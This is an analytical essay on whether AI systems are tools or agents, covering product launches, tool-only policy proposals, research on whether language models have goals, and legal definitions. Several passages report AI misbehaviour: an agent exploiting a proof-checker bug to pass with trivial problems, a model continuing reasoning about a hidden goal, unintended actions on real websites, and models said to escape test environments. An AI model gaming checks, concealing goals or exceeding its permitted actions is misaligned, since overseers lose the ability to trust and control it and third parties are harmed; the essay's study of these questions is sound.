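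Part of this half is verbal, because Branwen uses "action" broadly. It covers a network's choice of which parts of an image to examine and a training program's choice of how much to adjust the network. Karnofsky could accept that a tool does all of this. The program that looks for the melting point selects experiments for what they will reveal, so it is an agent-3 in a narrow sense. But if a technician carries out each experiment, it isn't an agent-2, and there is no reason for it to have any goal except finding the melting point.

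The substantive claim is that the most capable systems will have to gather their own data from the outside world. Genewein and colleagues give this some support, suggesting that if developers run out of good human data, they may be able to continue by training on data that AI systems generate through their own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. That would be a problem for LawZero's plan to train only on data that people have fixed in advance. But it would not force developers to sell the resulting system as an agent-2, since they could let it explore during training and then give customers a version that only advises.

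### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives the most developed alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, rather than the single agent that can do everything, which people tend to imagine. One service would develop new services, so the collection could learn to do almost anything even though no single part had broad goals or worked on improving itself.

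A company looking for a new drug, for instance, might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are poisonous and a third to design a clinical trial. Each would finish its task and stop, and people would decide what to do next. AI could also speed up AI research in this way, with different services writing code, running tests and suggesting designs. Drexler accepts that people will build agents too, but he denies that they have to in order to get very broad capabilities.

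Branwen's essay lists Drexler's report as further reading and summarizes it as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The two therefore make opposing forecasts about the market, but they disagree less about what is possible. A service that books flights without asking is an agent-2 with a bounded task, which Drexler's account allows. Their real disagreement is about how much people lose by dividing work into bounded tasks and making the connecting decisions themselves.

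General-purpose models have so far been a problem for Drexler's picture, since one model can write code, plan trips and summarize medical papers. His picture is a somewhat better fit for the way companies combine models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, now send different tasks to different models to save computing power. But OpenAI still sells the combination as an assistant that acts for its user, so dividing a system into parts doesn't by itself keep people in charge of the decisions.

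### What people are buying

By 2025 the industry was fairly clearly moving towards agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift towards systems that take a general instruction, then make and carry out complex plans. Its example instruction, from the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Meta both launched agents for the general public. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. At first, individuals could get them only on a $100-a-month plan, partly because they need so much computing power. In December, OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan after its researchers had made the models more efficient.

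A Dot can also take on a standing assignment. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of watching an internet bill, flagging a price rise and looking for a better deal after the user has closed the app. In Bostrom's terms, this is a small step from a genie, which waits for its next command, towards a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate.

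Meta's agent, Muse, plans how to fulfill a request and carries out the plan once the user authorizes it. A separate agent, Sentinel, helps ensure that Muse does only what the user has approved, according to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026). *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts within about six weeks. That figure counts accounts, not regular users, and it is small beside the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's other apps on an average day. But Meta has a strong reason to push for more users, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to earn more per user than those apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026).

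These products are evidence for what Tallinn and Branwen said about agent-2s. Connecting a predictor to the world was easy and tempting, and competing companies did it within a few years of the first popular chatbots. Karnofsky could reply that the companies were very confident in the safety of their products, as he had said they would be. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the companies clearly didn't wait until people could follow the models' reasoning in detail.

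But Karnofsky was partly right about approval. American users approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts a refund request only once the user approves. The Dot does the low-stakes steps alone and asks before the one that involves money, as the calculation about approval predicts. If that calculation is right, approvals will become rarer as agents get more reliable.

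AI has also completed long tasks on which step-by-step approval would be very slow. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A person reading one line per second would need about 139 hours only to read the code. They also cite AI that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. These results support Branwen's argument about speed, and again they mainly concern agent-2s.

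None of this shows that the agents are also agent-3s, since a program could send a million emails a day without approval by following a fixed script. Better evidence comes from what agents do when their usual methods fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. When the agents struggled, one discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial problem. Many others copied the trick, while some objected, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott.

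The agent that found the bug seems to be an agent-3 with respect to passing the checker, because it looked for another way to pass when honest proofs became too hard. The agents that copied it are weaker evidence, since they may only have been imitating a method that worked. Either way, the episode is better evidence about agent-3s than Muse's 10 million accounts are.

### Proposals to build only tools

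Some people accept that the market favours agents and conclude that governments should intervene. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that systems that lack at least one of the three can provide most of the benefits. He proposes legal limits on how much computing power developers may use, and much stricter liability for systems that combine all three.

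Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the same institute, also calls for tool AI in his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He means AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He wants binding safety standards like those for other powerful technologies.

Neither Aguirre nor Tegmark uses "tool" quite as Karnofsky did. A self-driving car carries out its own plans, so Karnofsky would call it an agent, but Aguirre could accept it as a tool because it does only one kind of job. Tegmark's definition depends on control, so an agent-2 that reliably stopped when told to might also qualify. A law that permitted only "tools" would therefore ban very different products depending on whose definition it adopted.

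Some argue that economic pressure will keep such restraint from lasting. Genewein and colleagues expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive in training and in use. Countries that regulate alone may lose ground to rivals, and developers may move to places with weaker rules. Military history gives some support for this argument. Branwen notes that the United States had promised to involve a person in every decision by an armed drone, but that by 2019 Pentagon documents were discussing autonomous weapons whose decisions people could only audit afterwards.

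But Aguirre and Tegmark want laws because of this economic pressure, so the pressure isn't an objection to their proposals. The earlier calculation about approval counts only losses to the user. If an agent's mistakes mostly harm other people, users will stop checking too early, and liability rules could correct this by making someone pay for the harm. Branwen also allows that regulation and fear of disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents. Genewein and colleagues go further and say that large accidents could make major advances politically or commercially infeasible even if technically possible.

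People still disagree about whether governments can keep to such limits while others don't. Tegmark argues that they can, because a country gains nothing by building an AI that it can't control, so the United States and China would each have a selfish reason to set standards. His argument applies only to systems that governments believe would endanger their own countries. It doesn't cover an agent that saves its users an hour a day and occasionally harms a stranger, and a country that banned such agents would give up something useful. Aguirre's and Tegmark's case is therefore strongest for the most capable systems and weakest for products such as Dots and Muse.

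### What would show that the tool camp was right?

Karnofsky's forecast would have been supported if companies had offered advisers and agents at similar prices and most customers had chosen advisers even for routine jobs. The launch of Dots and Muse makes that unlikely for errands, but customers could still prefer advisers for work such as medicine or engineering, where mistakes are serious and experts can check the advice.

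A direct test would give the same model the same jobs with and without a person approving each important step, then compare the total cost, including losses that mistakes cause other people. Researchers have often tested only one side. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) points out that the usual benchmarks tested programming agents alone, even though companies had built many of them into code editors to work with a programmer. If teams of people and AI kept their advantage as the models improved, Branwen's argument about the market would be wrong for that kind of work. Chess suggests that the advantage disappears, but the rules of chess fix the player's goal, while a customer may not know what they want until they see a draft.

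Drexler would be right if companies that used bounded services, with people making the decisions in between, developed drugs or software about as fast and cheaply as companies that handed whole projects to general agents. Aguirre and Tegmark would be right if countries that restricted autonomous general systems could enforce the rules, still get most of the benefits in fields such as medicine, and avoid falling behind countries without such restrictions. The restrictions could work even if Branwen is right about what customers want, just as a ban on leaded petrol can work although leaded petrol is cheaper to make.

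## Do language models have goals or only act out characters that do?

Much of the text that language models learn to predict is about people who want things. A model can continue a salesman's pitch, but that alone doesn't show that the model wants to sell anything. So when an agent built on such a model fails a test and looks for another way to pass, one can say that the agent has the goal of passing, or that the model is only writing the part of a character with that goal.

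### Characters without an actor

The second description comes from *Simulators*, an essay that a writer called Janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. People had argued for the previous decade over whether agents, genies or oracles would be safest. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Janus answered that language models such as GPT are none of these. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra.

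Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this idea to chatbots. A chatbot of that time began every conversation with hidden text that described a helpful assistant and gave some sample dialogue. The model then wrote a likely continuation of the text, which was what such an assistant would say.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user asks some yes-or-no questions and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it never settled on one. Similarly, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as "role-play all the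 way down" and conclude that the simulator, the system that produces the characters, has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own.

They were writing about models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and they said it was unclear whether the distinction between simulator and character would survive it. They also conceded that the distinction starts to look moot once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account. A user tricked into sending real money loses it even if the agent was only playing a role.

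### The Assistant

The main current version of this view comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic, in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training (post-training) refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think we can reasonably attribute goals to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a novel, even if we can't reasonably attribute them to the model.

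This helps explain some odd results. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This no longer happened when the training prompts asked for insecure code. Sabotaging code unasked suggests a malicious character, while doing it on request suggests one that follows instructions. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Its post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but the goal is a stock example in stories about AI takeover.

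Marks and colleagues aren't sure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. On the "operating system" view, at one extreme, the model only runs the simulation and the characters have all the agency. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster and at the other extreme, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which character appears. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about doing so.

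### Goals as dispositions

On the opposing view, a system has a goal if it behaves in the right way, whatever produces the behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses one form of this view, interpretationism, which, like Dennett's account, attributes beliefs and desires to any system whose behaviour they explain well. Ward describes dispositional theories, on which what a system believes or intends depends on how it is disposed to act.

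Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that many theories of the mind, combined with the leading theories of wellbeing, imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing. Their main example is the language agent, a program that stores a model's memories and plans as text, consults them when choosing what to do next, and can keep the same plan for days.

Simon Goldstein is more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, written with Levinstein. For a chatbot to have a mind, they require both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. For example, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. A separate program could then work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with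 an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The evidence about action is weaker. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they make plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider it decisive.

An actor playing Hamlet seems to be a counterexample to the dispositional view. He sets out to avenge his father every evening, but he doesn't want revenge. A dispositionalist can answer that the actor isn't disposed to take revenge in general, because he goes home when the play ends and wouldn't stab the other actor with a real sword. This is a good answer, and it means that both sides should care about whether a model's apparent goal persists when the context changes. A goal that disappears with each change resembles the actor's, but the comparison becomes less useful if the goal persists.

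### Banning the words

Suppose both sides stop using "goal", "want" and "role-play", along with close substitutes such as "aim" and "pretend". They can still ask:

1. Does the behaviour persist across prompts, personas and tasks?
2. Does it adapt when circumstances change?
3. Does a representation of the outcome, somewhere inside the model, help to produce it?
4. Did reinforcement learning change any of this?

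The first question has the most direct evidence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities on a task they have been given. Their score is:

score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. To find out how well a model could do, the researchers first had it estimate one block's height as a separate task. They then simulated the towers that a builder with the same estimation errors would choose.

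Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model would average 17 cm if it made full use of its measuring ability, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is then (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow, so the score separates effort from ability, unlike the definitions of goal-directedness discussed earlier.

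Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each version of each task. Most of the models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on.

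The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell far short of what it could have achieved.

These models are now old, so their low scores may not apply to current ones. The test also covers only goals that the prompt supplies. A model that measures each block once may lack persistence, or it may be persistently trying to finish quickly because its training taught it to.

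Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant's behaviour often disappears outside conversations. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the formatting that normally marks a user's message, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This is evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since a model with fixed aims of its own would presumably pursue them in files as well as in chats.

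### A model in a maze

On the second question, Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down partway through. The models that scored higher on the main tasks were generally also more willing to rebuild it, except for the Gemini models.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both adaptation and what happens inside a model. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on square mazes in which it had to reach a target. The model could see the whole maze and moved one step at a time. It chose a best move about 97 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 per cent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on habits such as moving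 right.

The researchers also put a locked door in the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A supporter of the simulator view could say that the model was partly writing the story of a typical game, and a dispositionalist could say that it had a second, weaker desire for keys. Both would expect it to go after other objects that matter in games, such as coins, and would not be surprised if it ignored an equally useless brick.

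Kenton and colleagues proposed a somewhat different test with their mouse on ice. Applied here, it would mean telling the model that "left" now moves it right and seeing whether it reversed its choices.

To answer the third question, Arghal and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the language model's internal activity. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. Its predictions of the target's position were usually close, within two steps on average even in the largest mazes, but its predictions of walls were imprecise.

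The researchers then used the probe's map to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the map had been accurate. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to head for the target. Another probe predicted the model's next move with 66 per cent accuracy once the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning began, a probe could predict all of the first five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

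These results show that the model contains information about the target and the route, but not that this information produces the moves. When the researchers changed the model's internal activity to match a maze with a different target or starting square, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once and at particular points in the text. The prompt also states where the target is, so a model would probably encode that location whether or not it was heading there, just as it presumably encodes useless keys.

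The causal evidence about character traits is better. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening patterns of activity associated with sycophancy or secrecy made the Assistant more sycophantic or secretive. Similar experiments on outcomes would be more relevant to whether language models have goals. Chalmers suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that examining an AI system's internal processes might reveal its goals and plans.

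### Before and after post-training

A coin-tossing experiment by Marks and colleagues gives some evidence on the fourth question. They wrote a message in which a user says a coin will decide which of two tasks the model gets. One was a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 had preferred in earlier tests, such as a problem about dice, and the other was one it had avoided, such as writing a program to help poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to finish the user's sentence rather than reply to it.

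In this example, where heads meant the dice problem, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The pattern held across 50 versions of the message, including versions that reversed heads and tails. Before post-training, the same model usually gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

Post-training therefore created a preference that affects text outside the Assistant's own lines. This counts against the idea that the model is still purely a predictor, since a fair coin's odds don't depend on which task the Assistant prefers. But Marks and colleagues point out that several views can explain the result. The model itself may have acquired the preference, the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to write stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect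 of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of post-training. Researchers could investigate this by repeating it on copies of the model saved after each stage.

Reinforcement learning can produce systems that steer towards outcomes without imitating anyone. Networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. It is less clear what happens when developers apply reinforcement learning to a model that can already imitate people. Marks and colleagues think training will tend to reuse the characters the model has already learned, because that is simpler than building a new mechanism. They expect longer post-training to leave more room for aims that belong to no character, though they hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. If the model's goals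 do still come from its characters, LawZero's worry about what models pick up from human writing becomes more important.

### Who disagrees about more than words?

Shanahan and colleagues differ from the interpretationists mostly in wording. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it says France. They deny that it literally believes this, but they predict that it will keep saying France if the user regenerates the answer many times, whereas a chatbot that was making things up would give varied answers. An interpretationist would count that consistency as evidence of a belief. The two sides could differ in the same way over how to describe apparent goals, but they would disagree about what the chatbot does only if they answered one of the four questions differently.

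Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could also agree with a supporter of the operating-system view, because they are talking about different things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute desires to the whole language agent, including its stored plans, while the supporter attributes them to the Assistant and denies them to the network underneath. Goldstein's two papers don't contradict each other either, since an agent that saves its plans may have more stable dispositions than a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh.

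The claim that even a model without post-training has one goal, to role-play well, is just another way of describing a simulator unless it comes with a prediction. One such prediction is that the model will steer conversations towards text that is easier to predict. Pretraining does not reward such steering, because the text is already fixed.

The dispute between the operating-system and shoggoth views is substantive. If the first is right, someone who fully understood the Assistant would be surprised only by the model's mistakes. If the second is right, the model might stop playing the Assistant in an unusual situation and do something that no such character would do.

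Marks and colleagues give an example of how one might test less extreme cases. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as Alice, who knows the results but lies about knowing them, or it might switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who is telling the truth. Either would pass the training. Asking about the Olympics and a 2022 election in the same question could distinguish them, because Alice would know who won the election and Bob would not.

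Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, though the effects were minimal in the cases found so far. A supporter of the simulator view would say the model was writing the part of an assistant too eager to finish its work. A dispositionalist would say Claude wanted to finish the work and gave too little weight to the limits on how it could do so. Engineers would have the same reasons to worry under either description. To prevent further cases, they would need to know whether the behaviour persists under different instructions and which part of training produced it.

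### Consciousness

None of these tests shows whether a model is conscious. When Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no-one at home", they deny both that a chatbot is conscious and that it has an agenda of its own. The experiments bear only on the second claim. Lederman and Mahowald also separate goals from consciousness. They note that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have desires, and they make no claims about consciousness.

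Whether a model's welfare matters may depend on whether it is conscious, even if having goals does not. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit argues against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that a system without consciousness, or at least sentience, has no welfare. Both sides could accept every result from the blocks, the mazes and the coin and still disagree about this.

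## When does the choice of word matter although the facts are agreed?

Engineers who want to stop a model from taking unintended actions need to know how it behaves, and they can call it whatever they like. Judges and insurers often have less freedom, because a statute or contract already uses a particular word and somebody has to decide what it covers. Chalmers gives an example from a Monty Python sketch, in which a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. He and the other man know what they have said to each other, but they can't tell whether the customer got what he paid for until they settle what counts as an "argument".

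An insurance policy that excludes losses caused by "autonomous agents" could lead to the same kind of dispute. Suppose a firm's AI drafts payments, a clerk approves them in batches of 200 without reading them, and one payment sends $90,000 to a fraudster. The firm and the insurer could agree about every step and still disagree about whether an autonomous agent caused the loss. Their dispute would be verbal, but it would affect whether the policy covers the $90,000.

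Chalmers also points out that some words carry strong associations. A philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture", but whether a community calls an act torture may still seriously affect its attitude towards the act. "Tool" and "agent" have milder associations. We don't usually blame a hammer for a badly built shed, so calling an AI a tool suggests that a person is to blame when it goes wrong.

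### Negotiating what a word means

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call some of these disputes metalinguistic negotiations. Each speaker uses a word in their own way, and by doing so recommends that use to the other. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie taste a chili they are cooking together. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree on what it tastes like, and no fixed threshold makes one of them right. They still have a reason to argue because cooks who agree that a chili is "spicy" tend to stop adding spice.

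The same thing can happen with words that seem to have a fixed meaning. Plunkett and Sundell discuss an argument on sports radio about whether a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes should include the racehorse Secretariat. Everyone knew how fast he was and which races he had won. One side applied "athlete" to animals and the other never did, so on this account each side said something true in its own sense of the word. Distinguishing the two senses would not have ended the argument, because people still wanted to know who belonged on the one list. Plunkett and Sundell add that the speakers probably cared about the word because they disagreed about which creatures deserve that sort of recognition.

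This suggests that a dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation when the speakers know the same relevant facts, still apply the word differently, and care about something that depends on which use prevails. It differs from a dispute about how people already use a word, such as what counts as "tall" in a particular country, which someone who lives there can get right or wrong. Callie could accept that most cooks would call the chili spicy and still think that she and Oscar should set a higher standard.

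One objection is that people in these arguments don't think they are arguing about words. Someone who phones a radio station to say that Secretariat was no athlete would probably say they were talking about the horse. Plunkett and Sundell answer a similar worry about moral disputes by saying that ordinary speakers have many mistaken intuitions about language, and that the difference is too subtle for most people to have any intuitions about it. That seems fair, but it means we can't confirm that a dispute is about words just by asking the speakers. A safer test is to ask what would make them withdraw their claim. If a discovery about the horse would make them withdraw it, the dispute is at least partly about the horse.

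Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can’t Do*, objects that negotiating a word's meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people who mean the same thing by "cruel" can still have a dispute about values if they disagree about whether cruelty is ever justified. Two librarians can negotiate whether to call a 90-page book a "pamphlet" when all they want is a tidy catalogue. So even if people who argue over "agent" are negotiating its meaning, one still has to find out what else they disagree about.

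### Harari and Margaryan

In an interview on *The Daily Show*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself, and warned that it could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, a reply for the Oxford Internet Institute, calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thinks people should see AI as an advanced tool. Her reasons are of several kinds:

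| Margaryan's reason | What it concerns | What could support or undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts with forethought and intention, and can regulate and reflect on itself, which machines currently can't do | How AI works | Tests of each ability, once people agree what the ability is |
| Collaborators need comparable moral responsibility, which AI lacks | Partly how AI works, partly responsibility | Tests of what AI can do, and arguments about what responsibility requires |
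| Power that seems to pass to machines really passes to those who design and control them | Responsibility and power | Evidence about who makes the decisions and who can reverse them |
| How people talk about AI affects how they design, regulate and use it | The effects of words on people | Experiments with different wording |
| AI should remain under human control and serve human purposes | Human control | Moral and political argument |

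The first reason is the most directly about machines, and it may involve another verbal dispute. If forethought only means predicting the results of several options and choosing the best, a chess engine has it. Margaryan clearly means something more demanding, but Harari doesn't seem to require that of an "agent", since a system could make decisions by itself without being able to reflect on them as a person does. So the two could agree about what a system does and still use opposite words for it.

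Harari and Margaryan also seem to want much the same thing. He warns that people may lose power to AI, and she wants people to stay in charge of it. He uses "agent" as a warning, whereas she avoids the word because she thinks it takes agency away from people. Their dispute looks like a metalinguistic negotiation. Numbered terms probably wouldn't satisfy either of them, since they are addressing the general public, who will mostly hear just "tool" or "agent".

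Part of the dispute may still be factual. Harari's warning could mean that AI might take power that nobody decided to give it. If Margaryan believes that power will always stay with those who design and control the machines, the two disagree about what will happen. Recent incidents give Harari's side some support, because they show that people in charge of a model don't always control what it does. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

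But Jacobs was arguing for rules with penalties for the companies. Someone can therefore describe an AI as an agent that acts by itself and still hold its makers responsible, much as many legal systems make owners pay when their dogs bite people.

Margaryan could reply that people may draw the wrong conclusion anyway. An experiment could test this psychological claim. Researchers could give two groups the same story about a hospital program that recommends a fatal dose, calling the program a "tool" for one group and an "agent" for the other. They could then measure how much each group blames the program, the hospital and the manufacturer, and how carefully each group checks the program's advice. "Agent" might make people excuse the manufacturer, as Margaryan fears, but also check more carefully, as Harari would presumably hope, in which case neither word would be better for every purpose.

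### What companies are selling

The programmer Simon Willison avoided the word "agent" for years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. He collected 211 definitions on Twitter and used Google's Gemini model to sort them into 13 groups (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). The problem is much older than language models. Willison quotes a 1994 paper in which the computer scientist Carl Hewitt is reported as saying that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers.

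In September 2025 Willison settled on this definition of a large language model (LLM) agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A scaffold runs this loop around the model, and "to achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping condition. Willison considered requiring that a user set the goal, but decided against it because in some products one model sets goals for another.

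OpenAI's press pack defines an agent more loosely, as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". Willison added this definition to the collection in October 2025. OpenAI had also used the word for different kinds of product. Its "ChatGPT agent" operated a web browser, while its Agents SDK was a set of programming libraries closer to the idea of tools in a loop.

The same product can be an agent under one definition but not the other. A program that writes a long report overnight in a single step, with no tools, works independently but has no loop. A coding program that asks permission before every command runs tools in a loop but isn't very independent. OpenAI's definition is close to agent-2, a system that carries out its plans without a person approving each step, whereas Willison's describes how the software is built. Neither requires an agent-3, which selects its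 outputs for their expected effects. In Willison's definition, a "goal" may be only the condition that ends the loop, so a customer who buys an "agent" can't tell from the word alone whether it will look for ways around an obstacle.

Confusion over the word "agent" can make business surveys almost meaningless. Suppose that, out of 100 firms, 50 have a chatbot that answers each question in one step, 20 have a model that uses tools in a loop, and another 5 have replaced staff with such a model. Depending on the definition, 75, 25 or 5 per cent of the firms use agents. Willison suspects that survey questions about large companies' "agent strategy" are often about replacing staff, and thinks that companies with this aim will be disappointed. A seller who promises an "agent" and delivers a prompt with some tools attached may have kept the promise under one definition but not under another.

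Willison thinks that agents can't replace staff because a program, unlike a person, can't take responsibility for mistakes. Margaryan calls AI a tool, while Willison calls some of it an agent, but she would probably agree about responsibility, which is at least part of what matters to her.

Software teams have a related problem with responsibility, which calling the program a "tool" or an "agent" doesn't solve. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents to see what programmers could learn from them. They warn that a coding agent adding a feature may also decide how long to keep people's personal data. If a developer then approves the whole change, nobody may have made that decision deliberately. They recommend specifying in advance which choices the agent must refer to a person, keeping each change small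 enough to review, and recording who approved what. These steps help establish who is responsible.

### What the law asks

Some laws define a kind of agent. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing the step at the time, which is roughly an agent-2. Under the Act, courts may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The contract therefore still binds a person, even though the law calls the program an agent.

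Newer proposals often use other words. In November 2026, US Representatives Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that description is right, a court would need to decide what counts as an action, but not whether a model is an agent.

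Suppose a man asks an AI whether a tree is on his land. The AI wrongly says that it is, and he cuts it down. In a second case, the AI makes the same mistake and then, without asking him, hires a contractor to remove the tree. The neighbour loses the tree both times. The developer could be liable in both cases if displaying text counts as an action, as it does in the textbook sense of "agent", but only in the second if just hiring the contractor counts.

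The choice would also affect how companies design their products. If advice didn't count as an "action", a developer could avoid liability by having the AI propose the contractor and making the user press "confirm". That would protect the neighbour only if users checked before pressing it, and many wouldn't. It's also unclear whose intention counts when deciding whether a result is "unintended". If the man knew the tree wasn't his and lied to the AI, he intended the result but the developer didn't. The final bill could define both words. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

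Another US bill, the AI LEAD Act, would instead apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, so that people could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. The neighbour would then have to show that something was wrong with the product, but not that it had acted. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a deployer, a company that uses someone else's AI, could be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

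A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would exempt deployers and users. A developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model in the next five years. The developer would still be liable if someone else put the model in a loop and turned it into an agent-2. These two bills differ substantively because they would make different people pay, and neither rule depends on the word "agent".

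Europe's AI Act also mostly avoids the problem, because its broad definition of an AI system covers both systems that only advise and systems that act without approval. The older General Data Protection Regulation does distinguish them, by giving people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule on automated decisions to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and passes the number to lenders. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This holds even though the scoring system looks like a tool, since the agency reports a score and the lender decides whether to lend. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender might not know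 how the agency had worked out the score. By the same reasoning, a system that only makes recommendations could count as deciding if the people who receive them nearly always follow them.
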